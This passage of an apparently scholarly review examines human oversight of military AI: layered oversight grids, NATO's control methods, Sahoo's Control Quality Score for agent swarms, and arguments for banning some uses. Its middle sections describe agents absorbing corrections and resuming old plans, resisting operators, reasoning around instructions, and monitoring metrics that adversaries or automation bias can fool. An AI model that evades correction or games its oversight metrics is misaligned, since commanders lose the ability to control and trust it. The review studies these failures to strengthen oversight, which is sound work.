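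The framework assumes that people still choose the weapon's goal and the weapon chooses only the means. The instruments of oversight before deployment therefore stay the same. The mandate and the rules of engagement set the bounds, and a person enters the target criteria.

During deployment, the socio-technical and governance cells are empty. In the technical layer, the weapon runs its own feedback loop, much as a heat-seeking missile does. In the socio-technical layer, nobody controls the individual actions a fully autonomous weapon takes towards its goal. Verdiesen and her co-authors leave open how effectively an operator could supervise a less autonomous weapon, given its speed and complexity. In the governance layer, no independent institution monitors what the weapon does.

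The framework treats this last cell inconsistently. For ordinary weapons, it counts the targeting process as filling the cell, although the armed forces run that process themselves and no outside body monitors it. For autonomous weapons, it treats the cell as empty because independent monitoring is missing. But ordinary weapons lack independent monitoring too, and the targeting process does not stop when a weapon becomes autonomous. The difference is that a later inquiry depends more on monitoring when the weapon is autonomous. Investigators can ask a pilot why she fired, but they can find out why a drone fired only if somebody designed it to record that information.

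All three Dutch instruments still apply after deployment, though they may provide less information. A damage assessment can establish that the drone destroyed a lorry without showing why the software took it for a launcher. The officer who writes the after-action report may not know why either. A count of weapon uses for parliament would not show the mistake or its cause.

In 2021, Verdiesen and her co-authors suggested three possible remedies, which they left to future work: independent monitoring during operations, a new way for people to exercise control during use, or a technical mechanism that controls the system's goal. Independent monitoring would be the most contentious. An outside inspector with power to stop an attack would slow operations and need access to secret intelligence. Commanders would more easily accept an inspector who could only record events, and the records would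 still give later reviews some evidence that did not come from the people under review.

There is little evidence that the framework works. Verdiesen's thesis has sections on validation and on a simulation of two procedures, mission planning before a flight and evaluation after it. Neither procedure directly fills the empty cells for the deployment phase. No published field trial seems to have compared units that use the framework with units that do not.

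Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, extend the grid to military AI in general, but they illustrate it without testing it. They put the rules of engagement under governance during deployment, while the Dutch version puts them in the socio-technical layer before deployment. Both choices are reasonable, so the grid is more useful as a checklist than as an exact classification. Boardman and McNeish also list doctrine, command structures and legal advice to commanders under governance during deployment. None of these is independent monitoring, so the gap that worried Verdiesen remains even though the cell is filled.

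### NATO's research group and the bow-tie

The NATO research group HFM-330 worked on the same problem from the engineering side. Its field, human systems integration, treats a machine, its users and their organisation as a single design problem. The group's report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

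The report sorts control by whether people exercise it in real time or beforehand, whether one person or several exercise it, and whether it is direct or indirect. An operator who aborts a drone's attack exercises direct control in real time. An instructor who teaches crews to keep the drone away from lorry parks exercises indirect control beforehand. According to the news site Nordic Defence Sector, the report describes 17 possible methods of control, including design guidelines, ways to measure situation awareness, and training for organisations. It recommends no single solution for all systems.

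*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses a "bow-tie" model to show how such methods interact. It builds the model in steps, starting with one control loop, in which someone observes a situation and acts to keep it within a range they prefer. Influence becomes control only when it is strong enough to keep the situation within that range. Whether a situation is good depends on who is judging, and people often learn only in hindsight whether they were right to act or hold back.

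Flemisch and colleagues then add more people and machines. In a battle tank, the commander finds and selects the next target while the gunner concentrates on hitting the current one, so their loops overlap. A machine partner adds a loop that may run at a different speed and with different biases. Organisations and societies surround these loops with slower loops of their own. For example, automated trading programs contributed to a sudden stock market crash on 6 May 2010. Traders could not keep up with the programs, but regulators later added rules that changed the conditions in which the programs worked.

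The last step is to arrange all this around a critical event in a bow-tie diagram, a format developed in the chemical industry. The event is in the middle, with everything that leads up to it on the left and everything that can limit the damage on the right. If the event is the drone's dive onto the lorry, the left side might include the choice of training images, the tests, the search area and the operator's last chance to abort. The right side might include medical help, an inquiry, compensation and the withdrawal of the software from other units.

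The diagram ties each method to a harm it should prevent or reduce, which the nine cells do not. An armed force that has filled every cell could still discover that all the measures on the diagram's left side depend on the same poor set of training images. But a commander cannot use the diagram to work out how much safer each measure makes the drone. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet describe quantitatively when a small change will make such a system of people and machines fail instead of succeed.

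### Duties through a system's life

Boardman, a member of HFM-330, and McNeish explain how the group divides the work. For the group, control means that people can make informed choices early enough to bring about the effects they want from an AI system or prevent those they don't. An earlier NATO team had broken control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
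- the ability to change what the system does, live or through limits set in advance
- enough time to decide and act
- an understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system's current state and the reasons for its recommendations
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

Much of the oversight of a military AI system depends on people who finish their work before an operator uses it. Designers decide which functions go to the machine and build the interface that shows users what it is doing. They should treat the loss of human involvement as a risk in its own right and review it as the design changes. Testers should check whether the human role is appropriate in every intended use, and check again when the system is combined with others, because several systems together can behave in ways that none does alone.

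Before an operation, trainers prepare operators and commanders and test them on the system's abilities, limits and modes, under the conditions they expect to face. Commanders limit the system's behaviour, decide where, when and how to use it, and choose which functions a person controls in real time. After the mission, users need a way to report misuse or a loss of control. Boardman and McNeish consider these reports particularly important just after a system enters service, after developers retrain it, or when forces move it to a new environment.

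The group also drafted sample requirements that a ministry could put in a contract. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project must replace the bracketed text with a value and specify a test. For the missile battery, a project might require trained crews to recognise a mislabelled aircraft and cancel the launch in at least 19 of 20 simulated attacks. The group does not say how high such a figure should be, so a lenient ministry could set it low. Still, a written number gives outsiders something to dispute, unlike the word "appropriate" in the American directive.

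### Separating the task from its oversight

The grid and the life cycle list many people who influence a system, but do not always make clear who does the work and who oversees it. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework covers high-risk AI in general, separate a task layer from an oversight layer. In their medical example, the task layer consists of the search for bleeding in a brain scan, the software that flags suspicious areas, the doctors who use it, and the hospital's rules. The oversight layer has its own people, tools and organisation: a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who checks whether the software's performance is declining, the records they use, and the time the hospital gives them for this work.

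Overseers monitor information from the task layer and intervene in it. They cannot do the job without both the information and the ability to intervene. The layers are not fully distinct, since Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist who corrects a single AI-written report as a real-time overseer.

Under this distinction, the Australian commander who has ninety seconds to approve an ally's targeting recommendation is largely in the task layer. The commander is part of the process that produces the strike, so somebody else should be checking how often such approvals are sound. Many military policies treat the approving officer as the safeguard and specify less about who oversees that officer during operations.

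The model also gives a practical way to fill the empty governance cell. A ministry team outside the chain of command could receive the drones' target records every day and suspend the drones' AI model if attacks on lorries exceeded a set rate. The team couldn't prevent the first attacks, but it could intervene during a campaign, whereas the Dutch evaluation comes after the mission. Gaube and colleagues would judge such a team by whether harm became rarer and less severe. That is a better standard than whether every cell in the grid is filled, but it is hard to apply in a war where armed forces often don't know whom they have killed.

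### The danger that nobody answers

The main objection to layered oversight is that it can worsen the problem of many hands, until nobody is responsible. After the attack on the lorry, the developer can say that the drone passed its tests. The testers can say that they reported the error rate, the officials can say that they accepted it only for areas with little civilian traffic, and the commander can say that the map showed such an area. All of them may be telling the truth. Each extra layer adds another person to blame and may tempt everyone to check less carefully because others are checking too.

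The blame may then fall on whoever was nearest. Boardman and McNeish warn that people whom an armed force includes mainly to satisfy a policy can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system they could hardly influence. The term compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Defenders of layered oversight can reply that these people shaped the attack anyway, and that leaving them off the chart would only hide this. Accountability in Bovens's sense also doesn't shrink as more people share it. The testers must account for the tests and the commander for the search area, and neither account excuses the other. The framework also draws on the philosopher Robert Goodin, for whom being responsible for an outcome means making sure that some process will bring it about, checking from time to time that the process still works, and changing it if it doesn't. People can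 delegate the process but not this supervision of it. A minister who has never seen the drone could therefore have to answer for the fact that nobody was reading its target records.

The reply is sound only if armed forces do more than the grid requires. Gaube and colleagues want organisations to assign each oversight task explicitly, and Boardman and McNeish include a record of who is responsible for the AI's effects. A ministry could fill all nine cells with documents and still have no such record. It would also need someone responsible for how the cells connect, because in the lorry case every office did its own part and the mistake arose between the officials' condition and the commander's map. Even then, convicting anyone of a crime would still be difficult, as it is under meaningful human command.

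Several layers can also repeat the same mistake. In the Dutch system, the after-action report draws on the battle damage assessment, and the evaluation for parliament should draw on the after-action report. If the assessment records the lorry as a rocket launcher, prosecutors and members of parliament will both read that the drone hit its target. To catch the error, at least one of them needs information from outside that chain, such as the drone's recordings or testimony from nearby residents.

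## Measuring control over AI agents

Layered oversight is weakest while a system is operating. Verdiesen and her co-authors found that no independent institution monitors an autonomous weapon in flight, and a later inquiry can use only what was recorded. One response is to measure how much control people still have during the mission and restrict the system automatically when that measurement falls. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, which Sahoo set out in *The Controllability Trap* in March 2026.

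Sahoo objects to treating human control as something a system either has or lacks. An agent may obey corrections in trials and then resist them after hours of work with contaminated data. In one illustration, the agent makes 95 per cent of an operator's intended change in pre-deployment testing but only 40 per cent in the field. Nobody would notice the difference without measuring it. Sahoo wants commanders to ask how good their control currently is and whether it is good enough for what the system is doing.

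Earlier work treated control as less binary than Sahoo suggests. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation in 1978, and a NATO team later broke control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. Those schemes mostly help designers choose a control arrangement in advance, while Sahoo's framework measures control during the mission and attaches consequences to the results.

### Six ways to lose control

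The framework lists six failures. They come from abilities that conventional automation lacks, such as interpreting goals, revising plans and coordinating with other agents. A simple example of each:

1. **The agent misinterprets an instruction.** An operator orders it to "secure" a bridge, and it starts to treat every approaching vehicle as a threat.
2. **The agent absorbs a correction.** It accepts an order to search further north, but its next few revisions of the plan bring it back to the old area.
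3. **The agent resists the operator's information.** The operator reports that a convoy is civilian, but the agent trusts its own corrupted sensor data and keeps tracking the convoy as hostile.
4. **Irreversible steps accumulate.** The agent sends drones forward one at a time until too few have the fuel to return.
5. **The agent and the operator lose a shared picture.** After three hours the operator still has the original plan in mind, and the agent has revised it several times.
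6. **Control over a group collapses.** One drone behaves oddly, the others become more defensive in response, and soon several no longer accept orders.

The preventive part of the framework is meant to make these failures less likely. Before deployment, a panel of operators writes down what typical instructions mean, and evaluators check whether the agent interprets them the same way, including when a red team has manipulated the surrounding information. Operators also issue corrections in simulated missions. A large correction, such as an order to abort, must produce at least 90 per cent of the intended change, and a moderate one at least 60 per cent.

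Other preventive measures continue during the mission. The agent reports how confident it is in its main assessments and which sources it based them on. If the operator overrules an assessment, the agent must defer unless that would break a built-in safety limit. At regular checkpoints it summarises its beliefs, plans and commitments, and the operator confirms or corrects them. An agent that notices odd behaviour in another must report it to the operator and must not raise its own defences.

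The commander also sets an "irreversibility budget". Each action has a score from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a database, to 1, for something final such as transmitting permission to release a weapon. The agent adds up the scores as it acts, and must stop and ask for new authority when the total reaches the budget. Tracking the total is sensible because many small steps can commit a force as firmly as one large step, which a check on single actions would miss. The budget works only if those small steps have scores above zero.

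The detective part consists of six metrics and a combined score, which a commander sees on a dashboard. The software also occasionally sends the agents minor test commands to check that they still respond.

The corrective part takes effect when control declines. The governance software restricts what the agents may do, and operators can reset an agent's contested beliefs so that it rebuilds them from approved sources. Operators can also disconnect unresponsive drones from the group and try to recover them later. After any incident in which the combined score fell below 0.6, a review must establish what happened, why, and who is responsible.

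Sahoo divides this work among five institutional actors. Developers build the instruments into the agents. Procurement agencies test them and set the pass marks. Operational commanders set the budgets, watch the dashboard and respond to alerts. National regulators audit the tests and set minimum standards, and international bodies receive anonymised findings from the reviews. By naming an actor for each task, Sahoo goes further than the Dutch grid of nine cells. During a mission, however, the commander does nearly all the work.

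### The Control Quality Score

Each of the six metrics corresponds to one of the failures and runs from 0 (no control in that respect) to 1 (full control).

| Metric | Calculation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment | 1 minus the average distance between what operators meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction impact | The change the agent made divided by the change the operator intended, then divided by a target value; 1 at most | 0.6 |
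| Epistemic alignment | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, as a share of a set maximum | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility remaining | 1 minus the share of the budget already used | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation freshness | 1 minus the time since the last successful checkpoint, as a share of a set maximum | 0.5 |
| Swarm coherence | The share of agents that respond correctly and act in line with their last confirmed orders | 0.7 |

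The Control Quality Score (CQS) is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Sahoo chose the minimum because control is only as strong as its weakest part. An agent that understands every order but ignores all corrections would score well on an average, even though no commander would want to rely on it. The score determines which of five response levels applies.

| CQS | Level | What happens |
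|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Checkpoints become more frequent and the commander watches the dashboard closely |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Agents may take only reversible actions, and must synchronise with the operator before starting anything new |
| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Agents hold position and protect themselves; offensive action stops, and each action needs explicit approval |
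| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Agents return to base, hold position or power down |

Separate software enforces the restrictions by removing the agent's access to tools. Sahoo does not want to rely on telling the agent to be careful, because an agent that can reason about an instruction might also reason its way around it.

### Eight drones and five scores

Sahoo illustrates the score with a mission by eight drones. The score starts at 0.92, falls to 0.64 and then 0.58, and recovers to 0.71 and finally 0.86. The drones go from normal operations to elevated monitoring and then restricted autonomy, and return through the same levels. The commander gets a warning at 0.64, before the drones lose any freedom of action, and a review becomes compulsory at 0.58. A commander with only an abort button would have had to choose between doing nothing and ending the mission.

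However, the numbers do not fit the framework's formulas. At one point the drones make only 0.4 of the change that the operator intended, and the correction metric is 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6 (0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67). Figures elsewhere in the scenario imply a target of 1.0. With that target, both the metric and the overall score would be 0.40, the bottom of the restricted autonomy range. Any further decline would stop all offensive action.

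The pass marks before deployment also differ by the size of the correction, so a target that depends on size might explain part of this. But those pass marks are 0.9 and 0.6, and neither gives a target of 1.0. Whoever sets the target can therefore change the drones' response level even if the drones behave the same way.

The irreversibility budget causes another inconsistency. It is cumulative, so the remaining share cannot rise while the budget is fixed. Once that share reaches 0.71, the combined score cannot exceed 0.71 for the rest of the mission, yet the combined score ends at 0.86.

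Sahoo allows commanders to replenish the budget, which could account for the recovery. If the budget was 100 points and the drones had used 29, the commander would have to raise it to about 207 points for the metric to reach 0.86. The commander may have good reasons to grant more freedom after a careful look at the situation, but the metric would rise only because of that permission, since the drones would be no easier to control than before.

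The minimum also doesn't register a combined decline, although Sahoo claims it does. The score is 0.61 if one metric is at 0.61 and the other five are at 1, and it is still 0.61 if all six are at 0.61, which is much worse for the commander. The dashboard shows the individual metrics, so an attentive commander could see the difference, but the automatic response would be the same in both cases.

The response levels also conflict with some of the individual limits. Agents enter restricted autonomy once they have used more than 40 per cent of the irreversibility budget, and may then take only reversible actions. The budget alert comes only after 70 per cent, and the compulsory stop at 100 per cent. In normal use the agents would reach neither, so a commander who grants 100 points is in effect granting about 40.

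Checkpoints have the same problem. If the maximum interval is ten minutes, the score drops out of the normal range two minutes after each checkpoint and into restricted autonomy after four, even if the agents behave perfectly. Rescaling the metrics or using a consistent correction target would fix this. Nobody should adopt the formulas as they stand, but these errors do not refute the idea of measuring control.

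### What the metrics leave unmeasured

Even with better arithmetic, the framework would still need a way to obtain its six numbers. Interpretive alignment requires scoring the "semantic distance" between what an operator meant and what the agent understood on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard because the distance depends on the situation. "Watch the convoy" and "follow the convoy" mean nearly the same thing in open country, but quite different things if the convoy crosses a border. Sahoo lists the design of this distance function among the framework's unsolved problems. There is also no panel during a mission to write down what each order means.

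Even with a good measure of distance, the metric is an average. If an agent understands nineteen orders perfectly and completely misreads the twentieth, an order to abort, it still scores 0.95. Taking the minimum of the six metrics reveals a low score on any one of them, but not a serious failure averaged into a high score.

Observers may also be unable to tell whether an agent has misunderstood its commander's intent or shown good initiative. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* gives the example of an agent that reorders a force's priorities. The agent might have received new intelligence or misunderstood the intent, and the output would be the same. Researchers have proposed several measures of whether an agent is drifting from its goal, but none is yet standard.

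The correction metric is easier to calculate, since software can record where a drone was going before and after an order. But it measures only how much the behaviour changed. A drone that moves twenty kilometres when the operator asked for ten has a ratio of 2, which the formula caps at a perfect 1. The formula also ignores direction, so a drone that moves ten kilometres the wrong way could score 1 too.

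Epistemic alignment has a more serious flaw. It compares the agent's confidence with the operator's, so the operator has to state a confidence level for every key assessment, and the easiest way to do that is to copy the agent's. The metric detects open disagreement, but automation bias would improve the score. If the Australian commander who received an ally's recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94 had simply adopted that figure, the gap would have been zero and the score perfect.

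Swarm coherence is measured as a share of the group, so losing one drone from a formation of eight lowers it only to 0.875. If the other metrics are high, the mission stays in normal operations with one drone out of control. That may be tolerable if the drones only carry cameras, but if they are armed, a commander would presumably want to know about the first loss.

All six metrics could also be high during a disastrous attack. For example, the drone that mistakes a lorry loaded with pipes for a rocket launcher has interpreted its orders correctly and responds to corrections, and its operator also believes that the lorry is a launcher. The score measures whether people can direct the drone and share its assessment of the situation, but not whether that assessment is correct. The attack would not trigger the compulsory review either, because the control score never fell below 0.6.

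Gaube and colleagues set a standard of rarer and less severe harm. To show that the score meets it, a trial would have to find that missions with higher scores have fewer mistaken attacks, or that operators who see the score abort more mistaken attacks in time. No such trial seems to be available, and no published reply seems to have checked the scenario's arithmetic. Sahoo acknowledges that the metrics need empirical calibration. The thresholds of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 are evenly spaced, which suggests they were chosen more for convenience than on evidence that control changes at those points.

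Random variation could also affect the Control Quality Score. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. If the score varies that much, the difference between 0.64 and 0.58 may be random, even though it determines whether the drones may take irreversible actions. A score that hovers around 0.6 could switch their permissions on and off every few seconds, unless designers require it to stay above 0.6 for some time before they restore any permissions.

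An enemy could also exploit the thresholds by feeding false data into the metrics, making healthy drones restrict themselves and weakening an attack without shooting anything down. Sahoo recognises this danger and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them within approved limits. That would make the drones harder to manipulate, but their own commander would also find it harder to predict when they will stop.

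### Monitoring, intervention and the commander's load

Sahoo's framework keeps the basic structure of Sheridan's supervisory control, in which a supervisor monitors the task, but requires the commander to also monitor whether supervision itself still works.

The framework's most useful addition is probably its check on whether corrections take effect. When the operator of the robot arm at MIT pressed the stop button, the routine stopped, but an AI agent may acknowledge an order and then plan a way to resume what it was doing. Engineers therefore have to test whether an intervention changes the agent's later behaviour, as well as whether the agent received it.

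The framework also automates part of the intervention, because the restrictions begin without a human decision. This fits Bainbridge's advice on failures that develop too fast for people to respond, but her warning about alarms also applies. Somebody has to notice when the control score stays high only because a sensor is broken.

Commanders have to spend time setting budgets, taking part in checkpoints, stating their own confidence in the main assessments, watching seven numbers and deciding which drones to cut off. This workload rises as control gets worse, because elevated monitoring requires more checkpoints and minimal autonomy requires approval for every action. In the ten-minute example, staying in the normal range takes a checkpoint every two minutes. If each of eight drones needs its own, the commander has one every fifteen seconds. Under the fan-out formula, this time would count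 as interaction time, which lowers the number of drones one person can handle.

Sahoo accepts that operators may not cope and suggests that AI could take over routine monitoring. People would then also have to oversee the monitoring AI, and the framework has no metric for that.

None of the six metrics measures whether the operator is paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest measuring the operator directly. If operators spend less and less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped examining what they approve. The same could be true if they disagree with the agent less often as its work becomes more complex, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.

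Approval rates are hard to interpret on their own because they rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when reviewers approve its output out of habit. Planting known errors in the agent's output would separate the two explanations, because the organisation knows which items a careful reviewer should reject. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to missed errors by giving the reviewer a break, different work or more training. Armed forces could plant errors more safely in exercises than in combat, where a false target that nobody catches might lead to a real strike.

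Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring people is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. For example, an operator who knows that quick approvals look careless can wait thirty seconds before approving.

A fuller test would also look at what happens after the approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how good their interventions are, how long they take, how much mental effort the work requires, and whether the system recovers. An armed force could measure all five by giving crews prepared faults in a simulator. This is much closer to how Cummings and Mitchell studied drone operators than to a live score, and it does not require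 quantifying semantic distance.

### Other ways to put a number on control

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, from October 2026, measures control over cyber weapons that states operate. It scores how well the state understands the weapon (U), can predict its targets (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit its actions afterwards (A). It then adds the scores with different weights:

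Control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

A weapon passes if the total reaches a threshold that rises with the probability (π) that its most civilian-like target is in fact civilian:

Threshold = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. The paper sets R at 15 but notes that no court has adopted this value. This gives a threshold of 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Eleven real operations, including Stuxnet and NotPetya, scored between 0.19 and 0.66, below both thresholds.

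An average can hide a weakness that Sahoo's minimum would reveal. A weapon that scores 0.60 on override and perfectly on everything else gets a total of 0.88 and passes the lower threshold, even though that threshold is based on an override score of about 0.93. The paper acknowledges this and requires evaluators to check each component separately. The total then has no effect on which weapons pass, because a weapon that meets the standard on every component also meets it overall.

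The scores are partly reproducible. Three instances of a language model applied the paper's scoring rules without seeing its scores or one another's. Their scores were close to one another, and all eleven operations failed, as they had in the paper. But the instances gave the one system that had passed, a hypothetical defensive program, 0.80 to 0.82 instead of the paper's 0.91, which put it below the threshold. Agreement between copies of a model is weak evidence of accuracy, since they may share the same mistakes, and the paper says the exercise does not replace a panel of human experts.

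The paper also assigns the low score wherever the public record lacks information, which makes it easier to conclude that no real operation passes. It wrongly describes this bias as working against that conclusion. The conclusion probably holds anyway, because every component score would have to rise by 0.215 for the best of the eleven to reach the lower threshold.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a framework for AI agents in banking, recommends a profile with many dimensions, such as autonomy, reversibility and security risk, instead of a single score. Some dimensions are "hard gates", so a good result elsewhere cannot compensate for, say, the power to take irreversible actions. This would suit military agents too. An overdue checkpoint and a hijacked drone could both produce a score of 0.58, but the commander should call the operator about the checkpoint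 and cut off the drone. Sahoo's belief resets and isolation procedures already respond to particular metrics in this way, which makes the combined score less necessary.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to estimate how much of an outcome is due uniquely to the human. If an observer could predict every strike from the software's recommendations alone, the operator's share would be zero, however many times they pressed the button. The measure makes precise the worry that operators will approve whatever appears on the screen.

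A larger human share in the outcome is not always better. An operator who ignored the software and decided by tossing a coin would contribute a great deal to the outcome and make it much worse. People's impressions of their share are not a reliable substitute for measuring it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes the share a model predicts, the share people have in practice and the share they believe they have, which may all differ.

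The method is also hard to apply to agents. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adapts it to investigating past events, but must assume that the system's statistical behaviour stays constant and that a long enough record is representative of it. An agent that keeps memories between missions breaks that assumption, even if its software has not changed.

### Checking authority instead

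In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli proposes using software or hardware outside the AI model to check whether the system has authority for a particular action. This mechanism needs no overall measurement of control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a limited time and abort if it did not receive authorisation. An agent might be allowed to move a sensor on its own but need a person's explicit approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

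Engineers can test such a check more easily than a semantic distance, because the authorisation was either present or absent. As with Sahoo's response levels, the best feature is that the agent cannot argue its way around the restriction. But aborting by default is a poor choice for a battery that defends an airfield against missiles, where inaction may be the most dangerous option. The approach also still needs some measurement, because Oktenli wants the system to hand decisions back to a person whenever trust in its inputs drops, and that trust has to be measured.

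An authorisation does not show whether the person who gave it understood the situation, and neither does a high control score. Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that some agents displace human judgement altogether, in which case measuring control more accurately would not restore it.

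## The case that some uses cannot be overseen

Most oversight frameworks assume that people can stay in charge of a military system if they have enough information, time, training and authority. Some researchers and campaigners reject this assumption for certain uses and want governments to rule those uses out. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, rejects it for some AI agents that prepare information for commanders. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, add an objection based on human dignity, which better supervision would not resolve.

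### How an agent could displace judgement

Davidovic's paper of April 2026, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, is about agents that fuse data or manage a battle. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Her argument runs as follows:

1. These agents are useful because they take initiative, interpret unclear material, break a goal into smaller ones and draw on memories of earlier events.
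2. In doing so, an agent settles what to look for, which source to believe, what an order means and when the evidence is sufficient. Human judgement about a target consists largely of settling such questions.
3. Human judgement counts for something only if it is a key part of the explanation of why an attack turned out as it did.
4. The explanation of why a force hit one target rather than another usually lies in the information it had about them.
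5. If an agent selected and interpreted that information, a person's later approval explains very little, so it lacks substance.

Davidovic bases her data fusion example on Lattice, Anduril's software for combining thousands of sensors into one picture. There is no public evidence that Lattice runs on language-model agents, so she imagines a version that does. A commander says that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent searches every feed, finds a little blue matching the hostage's clothing on three cameras, and names the most likely truck. In her battle management example, a commander orders an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent divides this into surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then changes the priorities when a new radar track appears.

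Both cases are hypothetical, but Davidovic shows that the Pentagon wants something similar. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon promises agents for battle management and decision support, and its Defense Innovation Unit has offered $100 million in prize money for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

She considers several ways to keep people involved. Designers could program the agent to consult a person at fixed points, but a language model would still interpret that rule. A supervisor could monitor the agent live, but there would be so much data that another AI would have to do most of the monitoring. The supervisor would then be judging whether the software works properly rather than whether the target is lawful. Developers exercise judgement during design and testing, but the agent later rearranges its goals based on memories the developers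 never saw.

In the remaining case, a person makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect. A police officer told the prosecutor that the suspect had a gun and was in the area, but did not mention a video proving that the suspect was elsewhere at the time of the crime. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the officer's omission explains the charge.

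Davidovic discusses two responses for governments. The first is to ban language-model agents from these functions, which she considers unrealistic because armed forces and industry are already adopting them. The second is to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard. In that case, governments should develop new tests, including tests of people and agents working together, and require guardrails that no language model interprets. They should also limit how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

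Her recommendation fits awkwardly with her conclusion, because she argues that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for the foreseeable future but then explains how to reduce the risks of using them. Reducing the risks makes sense to people who value human judgement for preventing mistakes, since tests and guardrails might prevent them too. People who want someone to be responsible for each death have more reason to support the ban she sets aside.

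### Staff officers and existing intelligence work

Commanders have always relied on other people's interpretations. A staff officer who prepares a file on a target chooses the sources, resolves contradictions and decides what the commander needs to see. If approval lacks substance whenever someone else has shaped the evidence, much ordinary staff work fails Davidovic's test. Her own example has this problem, because a human police officer, rather than an AI system, misleads the prosecutor.

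The example also suggests an answer. An investigator can ask the police officer why the video was missing, and a court can punish the officer for hiding it, because judgement passed from one person to another. When an agent leaves out a video, the investigator may find that nobody decided to leave it out. This difference matters for responsibility. It matters less for safety, which depends on whether agents leave out important evidence more often than tired staff officers do.

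The argument may also rule out too much existing technology. Patriot fired on friendly forces partly because of wrong labels, but it is not an AI agent. Davidovic replies that people set the goals and thresholds of older systems in advance, so human judgement still helps to explain what those systems do. This reply works for rules that an engineer wrote, but it is weaker for image recognition software that learned from examples, because the developers may be unable to say why the software labelled a particular lorry as a launcher. She still thinks that human involvement can reduce the safety risks of such software.

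Davidovic adds to the difficulty by stating her standard in two ways. In one passage human judgement must be a "key part" of the explanation, and in another it must at least form a part. A commander who chose the mission and ordered the search for the hostage is surely part of the explanation for what follows, so the weaker standard would permit many agents. The stronger standard would exclude those agents, along with much intelligence work that few people want to ban.

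A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. When the agent identifies a truck, the commander can look at the three images, but would find it much harder to discover that the agent ignored a fourth camera, which showed the hostage getting out. A separate team could search a sample of the original feeds for such omissions, which would restore some human judgement but take time. When there is too much data to sample and the attack cannot wait, the commander's approval adds almost no human judgement. Governments could prohibit lethal attacks under those conditions without prohibiting agents from all data fusion.

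### Bans that last until conditions are met

Several groups want a wider but temporary ban. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. States could lift it once they had ensured, among other things, that the systems were predictable and explainable, did not rely on data that was unreliable or gathered in breach of human rights, and did not operate at a speed and scale beyond what users can mentally handle. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) covers a coalition statement that also asks technology companies to halt decision-support systems for targeting. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* reports that the signatories, including Amnesty International, do not believe technical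 safeguards alone can make these systems safe in current military contexts.

The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and having little time can limit what is feasible. Human Rights Watch has a good argument that a force that adopts AI in order to attack faster has created its own time pressure and cannot use it as an excuse. This does not apply to a ship's crew under missile attack, because the enemy set the pace. Armed forces would say the same of much offensive targeting, since a mobile launcher may drive away within minutes. They would be right about the launcher, but that does not justify rushing through a long list of buildings.

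In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), the engineer Mary Cummings, who studied drone operators with Mitchell, proposes banning generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (the false content it produces). This condition is easier to test than "meaningful" control, but it is narrower than Davidovic's concern, because an agent that never invented anything could still leave out the fourth camera.

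### The ICRC's two prohibitions

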